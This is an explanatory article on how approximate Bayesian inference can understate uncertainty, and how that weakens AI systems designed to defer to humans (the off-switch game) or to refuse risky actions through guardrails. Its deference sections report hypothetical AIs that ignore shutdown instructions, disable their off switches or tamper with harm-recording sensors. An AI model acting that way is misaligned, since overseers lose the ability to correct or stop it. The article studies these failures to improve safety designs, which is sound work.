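# Approximate inference that understates uncertainty, and what it does to AI systems meant to defer or refuse when unsure

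## What the AI's uncertainty is supposed to do, and how inference can understate it

In some proposals for safe AI, the system works out how probable each of several explanations of its data is, and it hands the decision to a person or declines to act when those probabilities leave too much doubt. The probabilities usually come from Bayesian inference, a set of rules for revising beliefs as evidence comes in. Applying the rules exactly in a large system takes too much computation, so engineers approximate. Many common approximations give less uncertainty than the exact calculation would, so the system may act when it should have deferred or declined.

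An AI system's uncertainty can make it defer, which means leaving a decision to a human when it is unsure what people want. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) modelled a robot that tries to do what is best for a human without knowing exactly what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and leave the human free to press the off switch. If the human chooses well, waiting benefits the robot because the human's choice is evidence of whether the plan is good. That benefit shrinks towards zero as the robot approaches certainty. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proved that, when the human makes mistakes, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it has some uncertainty.

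The other use is refusal when the system is unsure whether an action is harmful. A guardrail is a component that checks proposed actions. It estimates the probability that an action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate passes a threshold. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) compare the problem to a committee whose members hold different theories, all equally compatible with the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging the members' forecasts of harm is like taking a vote, which the right member may lose, so the researchers look for cautious theories that are still plausible. Whether the guardrail averages the theories or relies on a cautious one, it needs a sound estimate of how plausible each theory is.

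### From prior to prediction

Suppose an AI agent that tidies a company's computers is about to delete a folder. The folder holds either temporary files or the only copy of some records. The agent starts with a probability of 0.9 for temporary files and 0.1 for records, which are its prior probabilities. It then finds that someone edited the folder yesterday, which happens 20% of the time with temporary folders and 90% of the time with records. These two figures are the likelihoods, meaning the probability of the data under each theory.

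Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales:

P(theory | data) = P(data | theory) × P(theory) / P(data)

For the temporary-files theory the product is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and for the records theory it is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The two add up to 0.27, which is P(data). Dividing each product by this total gives posterior probabilities of about 0.67 and 0.33. The edit has raised the probability of the records theory from 0.1 to about 0.33.

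To decide whether to delete the files, the agent needs to predict the risk of serious harm. Suppose the probability of harm is 0.01 if the files are temporary and 0.9 if they are records. The predictive probability of harm is the average of these two numbers, weighted by the posterior: 0.67 × 0.01 + 0.33 × 0.9, or about 0.3. A guardrail with a limit of 5% would block the deletion. If the agent had kept only the more likely theory, that the files are temporary, it would have computed a risk of 1% and deleted them.

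*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes this danger and proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but pursues no goals. When several explanations fit the data equally well, the Bayesian calculation averages over all of them, but nothing in ordinary training makes a neural network keep more than one.

The 0.27, which statisticians call the evidence, becomes hard to compute when there are many hypotheses, because it sums over all of them. With two theories the sum has two terms. With 300 separate yes-or-no facts left open, it has 2^300 terms, roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros. If the unknowns are continuous, as the weights of a neural network are, the sum becomes an integral with one dimension per unknown, and Delaunoy (2024), in *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*, notes that even for ordinary scientific models such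 integrals can be hard to solve on paper. The Scientist AI proposal gives an everyday example. It is easy to say how likely the grass is to be wet if it has rained, but working out how likely it is to have rained if the grass is wet requires considering all the other weather that might have wetted it, and whether someone turned on the sprinklers.

Some algorithms avoid computing the evidence. Markov chain Monte Carlo moves from hypothesis to hypothesis so that, in the long run, it visits each in proportion to its posterior probability. It needs only ratios of posterior probabilities, in which the evidence cancels. But Bengio and colleagues judge that these methods can be very slow and inaccurate. The main alternatives are variational inference, which picks the member of a simple family of distributions closest to the posterior, and amortized inference, which trains a network once to produce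 approximate posteriors quickly for new cases. By convention, p is the exact posterior and q is the distribution a practical method produces instead.

### Uncertainty that data can remove, and uncertainty it cannot

The 31% risk in the folder example comes mostly from ignorance. Looking inside the folder would change it to about 1% or about 90%. A different action might carry a 31% risk under every theory, in which case looking further wouldn't change the risk.

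The first kind of uncertainty is usually called epistemic. It reflects a lack of knowledge and should shrink as training data accumulate, according to *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers. The rest, called aleatoric, comes from the randomness of the process itself and can't be reduced. The two parts add up to the total variance. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability 0.31, the variance is about 0.21. About 0.18 of this comes from the disagreement between the two theories and only 0.04 from the randomness left within each (the parts are rounded), so about 83% of the uncertainty is epistemic. Machine learning papers more often apply the same idea to entropy, another measure of spread.

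The boundary between aleatoric (irreducible) and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the arithmetic suggests. A coin toss is the textbook case of irreducible chance, yet someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) concludes from this that the distinction has a clear meaning only inside a given model. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds contradictions in the whole scheme, but allows that one can reasonably call uncertainty epistemic if new data resolves it. That practical sense is enough for a safety trigger (a rule that makes the system defer, refuse or ask), because asking a person is useful when the answer could change the estimate. Epistemic uncertainty is also the kind that is lost when an approximation drops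 a theory.

### Too narrow, or wrong too often

People call an uncertainty estimate "overconfident" for two different reasons. The estimate may be narrower than the exact posterior for the same model and data, which is called underdispersed below. Or it may be wrong more often than its stated probabilities allow, which is the only sense in which "overconfident" is used below. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by using separate symbols for the trained system's output, the exact posterior and the true process behind the data. The output differs from the exact posterior because computing power is limited. The exact posterior can itself be mistaken because of a bad prior, too little data or a wrong model.

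For example, suppose someone weighs an object 100 times and averages the readings, with no prior preference for any weight. If the model assumes that each reading's error has a standard deviation of 1 gram, the exact posterior for the weight has a standard deviation of 0.1 gram. The table varies the real error, the assumed error and the width of the reported distribution, and shows how often a nominal 95% interval would contain the true weight.

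| Assumed error | Real error | Reported width | True weight inside the 95% interval | Underdispersed? | Overconfident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 g | 1 g | exact | 95% | no | no |
| 1 g | 1 g | half the exact | 67% | yes | yes |
| 1 g | 2 g | exact | 67% | no | yes |
| 2 g | 1 g | half the exact | 95% | yes | no |

Someone who saw only the 67% could not tell the second row from the third. Better inference would fix the second but not the third, where the inference is already perfect. In the last row, two mistakes happen to cancel. Approximations can also make intervals too wide. *CLT in high-dimensional Bayesian linear regression with low SNR* (2025) found that, in one high-dimensional regression problem, exact 95% intervals covered the truth 95% of the time when the prior was right. Intervals from an approximation that treats the unknowns as independent could cover it more or less often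 than that, depending on the sign of one quantity in the problem.

The model in the third row is misspecified, meaning that none of the hypotheses it considers is true. Taking 10,000 readings instead of 100 would make the interval ten times narrower but leave its success rate at 67%. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, reviews theory showing that as data accumulate, a misspecified model's posterior settles on the hypothesis closest to the truth. The posterior's width then generally does not match how much the estimate varies from one dataset to the next, and more data generally do not fix this. *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties* (2026) fits a straight line to data from a sine wave. As the sample grows from 15 points to 250, the posterior tightens around a wrong line.

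Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, give an example in which a coin is fair, but the analyst considers only two hypotheses, a heads probability of 0.4 and one of 0.6, and starts with even odds between them. After x heads in n tosses, the posterior odds of the first against the second are (0.4/0.6)^(2x − n), which depend only on the difference between the numbers of heads and tails. A fair coin can easily give 510 heads in 1,000 tosses, but that lead of 20 heads over tails raises the posterior probability of the 0.6 hypothesis to 0.9997. This posterior is exact, with no approximation, and chance alone determines which hypothesis it favors. Only 27.2% of datasets of 1,000 tosses leave the posterior between 0.01 and 0.99, and at a million tosses only 0.88% do.

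Things are not much better when one hypothesis is closer to the truth. With 0.42 in place of 0.4, the first hypothesis must win eventually, but in 14.8% of datasets of 1,000 tosses the worse one still gets more than 99% of the posterior probability. Adding the fair coin to the list of hypotheses fixes this example, but an AI system that models the world has no list of what it left out, and Jewson warns that misspecification is possible even in some very complex models. A wrong prior does similar damage, and *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (2025) shows that the long-run guarantees of Bayesian intervals then fail in general.

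### Calibration, calibration error and coverage

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on 100 days and it rains on about 70 of them, the forecasts are calibrated at that level. For a guardrail, calibration would mean that about one in twenty of the actions it rates at 5% risk does harm.

Expected calibration error turns the comparison into a single number. The analyst sorts predictions into bins by stated confidence and finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of predictions that were right. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. For example, if a system gives 600 answers with 90% confidence and gets 80% of them right, and gives another 400 with 60% confidence and gets 55% right, its error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

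Expected calibration error can be low even when a system badly underestimates a rare danger. Suppose a guardrail is perfectly calibrated on 990 actions but gives ten others, in a bin of their own, a 3% risk of harm, and five of those ten do harm. The gap in that bin is 47 percentage points, but the bin holds only 1% of the actions, so the expected calibration error is 0.0047, which looks excellent. The measure also treats a gap the same whether the system was overconfident or underconfident.

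A credible region is a range of values that holds a stated share of the posterior, such as 90%. Expected coverage, which applies to whole posteriors, is how often the true value falls inside that region, averaged over test cases. Delaunoy measures it by repeatedly drawing a true value from the prior, simulating data from it, running the inference method, and checking whether the region contains the value. If the stated share is 90%, a method is overconfident when 720 of 1,000 regions contain the true value, an expected coverage of 72%, and conservative when 960 do. Delaunoy considers conservatism a much smaller fault in scientific work, because a region that is too wide only fails to exclude false values, while one that is too narrow can exclude the true one.

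Measures of distance from the exact posterior do not show whether an approximation is too narrow or too wide. In a demonstration by Delaunoy, a classifier scored 0.7 at distinguishing a too-narrow approximation from the exact posterior, and the same for a too-wide one. A score of 0.5 would mean it could not distinguish the approximation from the exact posterior.

Coverage tests also miss some problems. A method that ignored the data and always returned the prior would have perfect expected coverage but be useless. Because expected coverage is an average, it can also hide individual posteriors that are badly wrong. And when the test data come from the model's own simulator, as they do here, the test assumes that the model is right, so it would flag the second row of the weighing table but not the third.

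### From data to action

An AI system represents its uncertainty with an approximate posterior computed from data. It uses this posterior to estimate risk or value, and a safety trigger compares the estimate with a threshold to choose an action. In the folder example, the data were yesterday's edit, and the exact posterior gave the records theory a probability of 0.33. Suppose a practical method gives it 0.03. The estimated risk is then 0.97 × 0.01 + 0.03 × 0.9, or about 3.7%, which is under the 5% limit, so the agent deletes the folder. Any approximation that gives the records theory a probability below about 0.045 has the same result, however good it is on other questions.

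Averaging over theories can lose uncertainty too. A system with too many theories to average them all may draw a few at random from the approximate posterior and average those. If the records theory has a probability of 0.03 there, ten draws have a 74% chance of missing it, in which case the estimated risk drops to 1%. With the exact posterior, the chance of missing it would be under 2%.

Designs differ in what the AI does at the threshold. The predictor Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2026 withholds its answer when it estimates that answering would be too harmful compared with abstaining, and withholding the answer can trigger a safe fallback. In the off-switch setting, the robot estimates the plan's value to the human and compares acting now with waiting for the human's decision. If its approximate posterior leaves out the possibility that the plan is bad, waiting appears to have no benefit.

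## Deference: how much uncertainty makes an AI let a human decide

The off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues models the choice between acting and deferring as a comparison of payoffs. A robot has a plan worth U to a human, where U is positive if the plan helps and negative if it harms. The human knows U but cannot specify it for the robot, which has only a probability distribution over U. The robot can act at once, which yields U, switch itself off, which yields 0, or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets the plan go ahead, which yields U, or presses the off switch, which yields 0. Both players receive the same payoff, so the robot has no separate interest in staying on. Acting at once represents any way of bypassing the human, including disabling the switch.

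### A human who never errs

A perfectly rational human allows the plan whenever U is at least 0. Waiting then yields U if the plan is good and 0 if it is bad, which is max(U, 0). The robot doesn't know U, so it values waiting at the average of this quantity over its own beliefs, E[max(U, 0)]. Without the human, the best it can do is act if U is positive on average and switch itself off otherwise, which is worth max(E[U], 0). The value of deferring is the difference:

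E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This difference is never negative, because max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as both E[U] and 0. When E[U] is positive, the difference simplifies to E[max(−U, 0)], which is the expected harm the human would prevent, with the size of each possible loss weighted by its probability.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An assistant is considering booking Alice an expensive hotel, whose value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking outright is worth 10 on average. Asking her first is worth 18, because she says yes with probability 0.6 and then gains 30 on average. If the range is −10 to 90 instead, booking is worth 40 and asking 40.5, so the gain from asking falls from 8 to 0.5.

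For a bell-shaped (Gaussian) belief with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the value of deferring is

σ φ(μ/σ) − |μ| Φ(−|μ|/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of it. With a mean of 1, this comes to 0.40 when σ is 2 and to 0.004 when σ is 0.5, and it goes to zero as the belief narrows. A robot with a perfect human to consult would still defer at a σ of 0.5, but almost any drawback to asking would change its mind.

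### A human who sometimes errs

Suppose now that the human makes the wrong choice with probability ε, whatever is at stake. If the plan is bad, the human stops it with probability 1 − ε. If it is good, the human stops it by mistake with probability ε, and its value is lost. For a plan with a positive mean, deferring therefore beats acting by

(1 − ε) E[max(−U, 0)] − ε E[max(U, 0)]

Suppose the mean is 1 and the error rate is 10%. With a standard deviation of 2, the two averages are 0.396 and 1.396, and the formula gives 0.9 × 0.396 − 0.1 × 1.396, or about +0.22, so the AI defers. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the averages are 0.004 and 1.004, and the result is about −0.10, so the AI acts. The AI's decision changes only because the reported standard deviation is smaller, since the human and the AI's best estimate of the plan's value are the same in both cases.

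| Reported standard deviation | Probability that the plan is harmful | Gain from deferring, perfect human | Gain from deferring, human errs 10% of the time | Highest human error rate at which the AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 0.40 | +0.22 | 22% |
| 1.5 | 25% | 0.23 | +0.08 | 16% |
| 1 | 16% | 0.08 | −0.03 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.004 | −0.10 | 0.4% |

The AI stops deferring when the standard deviation of its posterior falls below about 1.16. If the exact posterior has a standard deviation of 2, an approximation that reports less than about 58% of that will make the AI act without deferring. Methods that treat related unknowns as independent can understate the standard deviation by that much. Acting is worth 1.00 under the exact posterior and deferring is worth 1.22, so the AI loses 0.22 by acting, although it calculates a gain of 0.10.

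Setting the formula to zero gives the last column of the table. In the hotel example with the range −10 to 90, the limit on the error rate is about 1.2%. Neth considers error rates above that quite ordinary, since the AI may mishear people, and people lie about what they want, sometimes to themselves. At any error rate above zero, however low, the AI stops asking once it is confident enough.

An error rate that ignores the stakes is a harsh assumption. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume instead that people err mostly on close calls, and that the human allows the plan with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)). A β near 0 describes a rational human and a very large one describes a coin flip. For a Gaussian belief, they prove that the gain from deferring is

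σ² × (how strongly the human's choice responds to U, on average) − |μ| × (probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess)

The variance σ² multiplies only the benefit of deferring, so the benefit vanishes as the robot's belief narrows, while the cost remains as long as the robot expects to be overruled now and then. With a mean of 1 and a β of 0.5, the gain from deferring falls from about +0.33 at a standard deviation of 2 to −0.10 at 0.5, so the reversal also occurs under this more favorable model of human error. People would sometimes want this reversal. The researchers give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

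### Beliefs of any shape

Real beliefs need not be bell-shaped. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, worked out the robot's best choice for any belief and any pattern of human error. Five numbers settle it: the probability that the plan is good, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it isn't, and how reliable the human is in each of these two cases. From their expected values it follows that waiting beats acting when

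P(bad) × average loss × P(human stops a bad plan) > P(good) × average gain × P(human stops a good plan)

The standard deviation doesn't appear in this inequality. It mattered in the Gaussian example because a narrower bell curve with a positive mean puts less probability on losses. With other shapes, an approximation can stop an AI from deferring by underestimating the probability of one unlikely outcome. Suppose a plan is worth +2 with probability 0.9 and −8 with probability 0.1, and the human errs 10% of the time. Deferring avoids an expected loss of 0.1 × 8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and gives up an expected gain of 0.9 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.18, so the AI defers. If its approximate posterior gives the bad outcome a probability of 1% instead of 10%, these become 0.072 and 0.198, and the AI acts. It stops deferring when that probability falls below about 2.7%.

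These models take the robot's belief as given, while *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* adds a step in which the robot forms it. The human first sends the robot a set of choices, such as which of two risotto recipes tastes better. The robot computes a posterior over the human's utility function from these choices, then decides whether to cook a new recipe, keep the old one or ask. If the human is rational, an uncertain robot always does best by asking, and a certain robot loses nothing by asking. If the human sometimes errs, the robot asks only if its uncertainty is large enough relative to the errors.

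In this model, a robot counts as certain whenever its posterior is a single point, even if that point is wrong. A system that learns one best estimate of what people want, as an ordinary neural network does, therefore never defers to a fallible human in the model, and the paper's simulations show the same result. If asking has any downside, such a system doesn't defer to a rational human either.

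In a follow-up paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) point out that people can look less reliable than they are. Developers of language models commonly ask people to pick the better of two answers without letting them say that the two cannot be compared. Someone forced to choose may pick at random and later reverse the choice, which the AI will treat as error. By the formulas above, an AI that overestimates human error must be more uncertain before it defers.

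### Uncertain, but still not deferring

The off-switch game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In one of their examples, a human wants to delete some files with an AI's help. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows which version the deletion code was written for. In both cases, the two versions are equally likely.

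| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the human's best policy is to allow the code only on version 2.0, which yields 1 on average. If the AI runs the version 1.0 code without asking and waits only with the version 2.0 code, the average rises to 1.75. Both therefore do better when the AI doesn't ask about the version 1.0 code, even though the human is perfectly rational and the AI has no idea whether that code will work. The researchers prove that always deferring is still among the best policies if the human knows everything useful that the AI knows.

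Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if a robot can learn about U from a source other than the human, it may prefer to disable its off switch, consult that source and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats this as a condition on deference that applies even when the robot is well calibrated.

The proof that deferring never loses resembles the theorem that free information never makes an agent worse off in expectation, which the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. The theorem assumes that the agent is certain to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, but real systems will at best approximate that rule. Neth shows that an agent that gives any probability to updating wrongly will, in some situations, expect to do better by refusing free information. An approximation could therefore undermine deference even if its posterior had the right spread. Neth's argument doesn't show how common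 such situations would be, and the loss from an overly narrow posterior is much easier to calculate.

### When the model of human preferences is wrong

When an AI's model of human preferences is misspecified, exact inference can be as dangerous as a bad approximation.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) simulated a robot that receives an order in each round and can follow it or do something else. The ten possible actions differ in several features, and the robot uses the orders to infer how much the human cares about each feature. When the robot's model lacked some of the features that mattered, it became overconfident and obeyed less than it should have. In some cases the human would have been better off with a robot that followed every order. With features missing, a sensible order can look like a mistake under every set of preferences the robot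 can represent, and the robot will then refuse it even if it is the first order. When the model instead included irrelevant extra features, the robot obeyed more than it would have with the correct model, and it still outperformed a robot that followed every order.

One result in the same study seems to contradict the signalling game. A robot that used a single estimate, the preferences under which the human's orders were most likely, was at least as obedient to the first order as any other robot that acts on an estimate of the human's preferences, including one with the exact posterior. The results differ because here the human speaks first, and the robot fits its estimate to what it has heard without weighing it against a prior. In the off-switch game, the robot must decide whether to ask before it hears the answer, and a robot with a single estimate expects to learn nothing by asking.

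Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that a small mistake in the model can stop an AI from deferring in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework on which the off-switch game rests. An AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with even odds, depending on the human's preferences. In 10% of cases a programmer has made a sign error, and the AI computes +54 where it should compute −50. The risky action then looks better whatever the human prefers, so the AI ignores both the human's advice and the instruction to shut down. As a result, the −50 outcome occurs 5% of the time and lowers the average value by 2.5, which is more than all the other cases can add.

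The AI in this example can have an exact posterior over the human's preferences and still calculate zero expected harm in the deference formula, because none of the preferences it considers makes the plan harmful. Better inference would not change that. Carey adds that designers will have to use approximations, which would also need to be free of serious errors.

Milli and colleagues recommend giving the robot a richer model than it seems to need and testing whether that model is adequate. The robot first obeys unconditionally for a while (ten orders in their simulation), then checks how many of those orders it would have followed if each had been the first. If it would not have followed nearly all of them, its model is probably missing something, and it goes on obeying. In the simulation, this helped when features were missing and did no long-run harm when they weren't. Carey objects that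 some errors would pass the test. An AI that cannot tell shutting down from another action will believe it has predicted the human perfectly and then keep choosing the wrong action. Carey prefers a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even if the rest of the system is faulty. In Carey's own examples, though, a faulty AI may find a way around the point where the button works.

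In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell said that a system should weigh each instruction against its own estimate where designers have good reason to think they have identified the relevant features, as in driving. Elsewhere, he said, it should defer, at least for a long initial period. That seems right, but it gives up much of the original hope that deference would follow from uncertainty without a separate rule. Hadfield-Menell also accepted that a system that had truly resolved its uncertainty would not need an off switch, but an overconfident system would also report that its uncertainty was resolved.

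*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* finds that deference also depends on the game lasting a single round. If there are a hundred rounds, a robot told to shut down may instead stay idle and propose something else in the next round. The essay treats this as somewhat reassuring, since the robot at least does not carry out the plan the human rejected. In a comment below the essay, one author illustrates Carey's point with an AI convinced that you love vanilla ice cream. It will attribute a request for chocolate to some bias of yours, whereas an uncertain AI might bring you chocolate. In the same comment, the author favors an assistant that asks only when it is really unsure, provided its uncertainty is calibrated.

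Other researchers would rather not base deference on uncertainty. *The Oversight Game* (2025), which studies when to use limited human oversight, does not rely on uncertainty about preferences. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) makes safety a separate objective that ranks above the task, and Benavoli and colleagues similarly give a shutdown instruction strict priority. An inflated estimate of a plan's value cannot outweigh an objective that ranks strictly higher, but the AI must still recognize a shutdown instruction, which the AI in Carey's objection could not do.

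### When overconfidence does no harm

An overconfident AI still defers if the human is reliable and asking carries no penalty, because the value of deferring is then never negative. If the AI is completely certain, that value is zero, and whether it defers depends on how the designers told it to break ties. But asking usually does carry a penalty, because people need time to read a proposal and think about it, and an assistant that checked before picking up each mug would be useless. In the Gaussian example with a perfect human, an AI with a standard deviation of 2 would ask as long as the penalty was below 0.40, while one with a standard deviation of 0.5 would stop asking once the penalty passed 0.004.

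Overconfidence also does no harm when the AI's best guess is right. If the exact posterior has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, the plan is good 69% of the time. In those cases, an AI that acts without asking does as well as one that asks a perfect human, and better on average than one that asks a fallible human. When the AI's best guess is that the plan is bad, too much confidence makes it switch itself off without asking. It may then waste a good plan, but it doesn't carry out a harmful one.

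Making the AI as uncertain as possible would not solve the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied the spread of the robot's belief in a version of the game where the robot first receives a noisy signal of what the human wants. The robot was most useful when this spread matched that of the exact posterior. A wider spread gave the robot a stronger reason to defer but made it less useful, and its usefulness fell faster when it had more actions to choose from.

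## Refusal: how a guardrail uses unlikely but dangerous theories

A guardrail often must rely on its own estimate of the risk, unlike the unsure AI in the off-switch game, which can leave the decision to a human who knows the answer. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio and colleagues compare ways to make that estimate when plausible theories disagree about the danger.

### Averaging the theories or assuming the worst

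Suppose an agent is about to restart a hospital server whose function it hasn't identified. The server may be idle, run backups, or carry the alarms from patients' monitors. The guardrail blocks any action with an estimated risk above 0.01.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability that a restart causes serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| Backups | 0.08 | 0.002 |
| Alarms | 0.02 | 0.9 |

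An averaging guardrail combines the harm probabilities as in the folder example and gets 0.0009 + 0.00016 + 0.018, or about 1.9%, so it blocks the restart. About 94% of that estimate comes from the alarm theory, which is the least likely of the three.

A worst-case guardrail takes the highest harm probability that any sufficiently plausible theory gives. To decide which theories are plausible enough, it ranks them from most to least probable and keeps a theory if

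P(theory | data) ≥ α × (total posterior probability of that theory and all theories ranked above it)

The designer chooses α, a number between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the set includes only the most probable theory, and smaller values include more. Since the total in brackets never exceeds 1, the set includes every theory with a posterior of at least α. With α = 0.001 the alarm theory easily qualifies, the highest harm probability in the set is 0.9, and the guardrail blocks the restart.

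The worst-case guardrail is more cautious than the averaging guardrail only if α is small. With α = 0.05, the alarm theory drops out of the set even though the posterior is exact. The highest remaining harm probability is then 0.002, so the worst-case guardrail allows a restart that the averaging guardrail blocks.

### Why the true theory stays in the set

The worst-case guardrail comes with a guarantee. Let P(i\*) be the prior probability of the true theory, and let δ be the chance of failure that the designer will accept. If α is smaller than δ × P(i\*), then with probability at least 1 − δ,

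true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory in the set

at every moment and for every action the guardrail might have to judge. The data need not be independent, which matters because an agent's actions affect what it sees next. If the three server theories had equal priors of 1/3, an α of 0.001 would satisfy the condition for any δ above 0.003, so the guarantee would hold with a probability of about 99.7%.

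The proof depends on how far evidence can mislead a Bayesian about a true theory. Suppose the folder in the earlier example does hold records. The records theory starts with a probability of 0.1, so the inverse of its probability is 10. The agent has a 90% chance of finding a recent edit, which would raise the probability to 1/3 and lower the inverse to 3. It has a 10% chance of finding no edit, which would lower the probability to about 0.014 and raise the inverse to 73. The average inverse after looking is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 73 = 10, the same as before.

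For any true theory, evidence never raises this inverse on average. If bad luck pushed the probability of the records theory down to a hundredth of its starting value, the inverse would rise from 10 to 1,000. If that had more than a 1% chance of happening, the average would exceed 10, which is impossible. An inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939 extends this 1% limit to the agent's whole future, however long it collects data. In general, the posterior of the true theory has at most a probability δ of ever falling below δ times its prior. If it never falls that far, the true theory stays in the set, because α is lower still, and the highest harm probability in the set can't be lower than the true one.

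The guarantee requires the true theory to be among those the system considers. The designer must also choose α without knowing which theory is true, so α has to be small enough for every theory that might be true. If 300 yes-or-no facts were unknown and every combination had the same prior, α would have to be below 1 in 2^300. Before any data came in, the set would contain every theory, including some that make almost any action look dangerous.

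Bengio and colleagues also prove a weaker bound that does not need the set. This bound is the largest product of any theory's posterior and its harm probability, divided by δ × P(i\*). In the server example, with δ at 1% and a prior of 1/3, it equals 0.018 × 300 = 5.4, which is useless because a probability can never exceed 1.

For independent observations from a process that doesn't change, a simpler rule provably works eventually. The guardrail picks the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and harm probability, then uses that theory's harm probability as its estimate. With enough data, the true theory becomes the most probable, so any other theory with a larger product must assign a higher probability to harm than the true theory does. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough.

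### What happens when the posterior is wrong

These proofs assume the exact posterior. An approximate method can lower the probability of the true theory without any evidence against it, and then nothing limits how far the inverse of that probability can rise. The next table shows how both guardrails evaluate the server restart when the method understates the probability of the alarm theory and splits the missing probability proportionally between the other two theories.

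| Reported probability of the alarm theory | Average risk | Averaging guardrail | Worst-case guardrail (α = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (exact) | 1.9% | blocks | blocks |
| 0.002 | 0.29% | allows | blocks |
| 0 | 0.11% | allows | allows |

The averaging guardrail fails once the reported probability drops below about 0.0099, roughly half the exact value. The worst-case guardrail works until the reported probability drops below 0.001, a twentieth of the exact value. If designers could prove that their method never understates the true theory's probability by more than a factor of ten, they could divide α by ten and keep the guarantee, but the guardrail would refuse more often. No positive α makes the guardrail consider a theory whose reported probability is zero, and some common approximations assign zero probability to whole groups of theories.

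More data would not always bring back a theory that the approximation has dropped. Bengio and colleagues consider a system that learns about harm from a recording process, such as sensors or reports. The label "harm" means that harm has happened under one theory, and that somebody has recorded harm under another. While the recording works, both theories fit the data equally well, so the ratio of their posteriors stays equal to the ratio of their priors. Their predictions differ only if the recording fails, for instance because an AI tampers with it. With a small enough α, the set contains both theories, and if tampering counts as harm under the first one, the guardrail can block even the first attempt to tamper. An approximation that keeps only one of the theories might keep the wrong one, even though its predictions would have been perfect until the tampering.

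### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a problem small enough for exact inference. An agent faces a "bandit", a slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten yes-or-no features that the agent can see, and a hidden list determines which features add to the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of listed features it has, and each pull adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The agent starts by assigning equal probability to each of the 1,024 possible lists and updates its posterior after every pull.

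If a reward exceeds a limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The limit is the average reward expected from the best arm, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous. This is meant to imitate cases where profit conflicts with safety. The agent favors arms with a high expected reward, and the guardrail rejects those whose estimated risk of explosion is above a threshold. An episode lasts at most 25 pulls and ends early if the guardrail rejects every arm. The results are averages over 10,000 episodes.

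For comparison, the researchers included a "cheating" guardrail that uses the true probability of harm. With a low threshold, it almost never let the bandit explode. With a threshold of 0.1, explosions were common, because a 10% risk on each of 25 pulls gives about a 93% chance of at least one explosion. Limiting the risk of each action therefore doesn't limit the total risk, even when the guardrail uses the true probability. The averaging guardrail had no explosions at low thresholds but many at higher ones, and it generally earned less than the cheating guardrail.

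The behavior of the worst-case guardrail depended heavily on α. With α near 0, it rejected almost every arm, so the agent rarely died but earned little, and raising the threshold hardly helped. With α near 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. The extra risk increased reward up to a point, but at a threshold of 0.1 so many episodes ended early that reward began to fall. At intermediate values of α, the worst-case guardrail did about as well as the averaging one, though which of them had fewer explosions and more reward varied. The rule for independent data, whose assumptions don't hold here, was about as cautious as the worst-case guardrail with a low α.

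In a separate run, the agent pulled arms at random, with no guardrail and no explosions, while the researchers checked how often the worst-case estimate was at least as high as the true risk. This happened more often than the theory requires. But for arms with a true risk of 50%, a large α usually led the guardrail to underestimate the danger. The overall rate did not show this because the overestimates came from safer arms.

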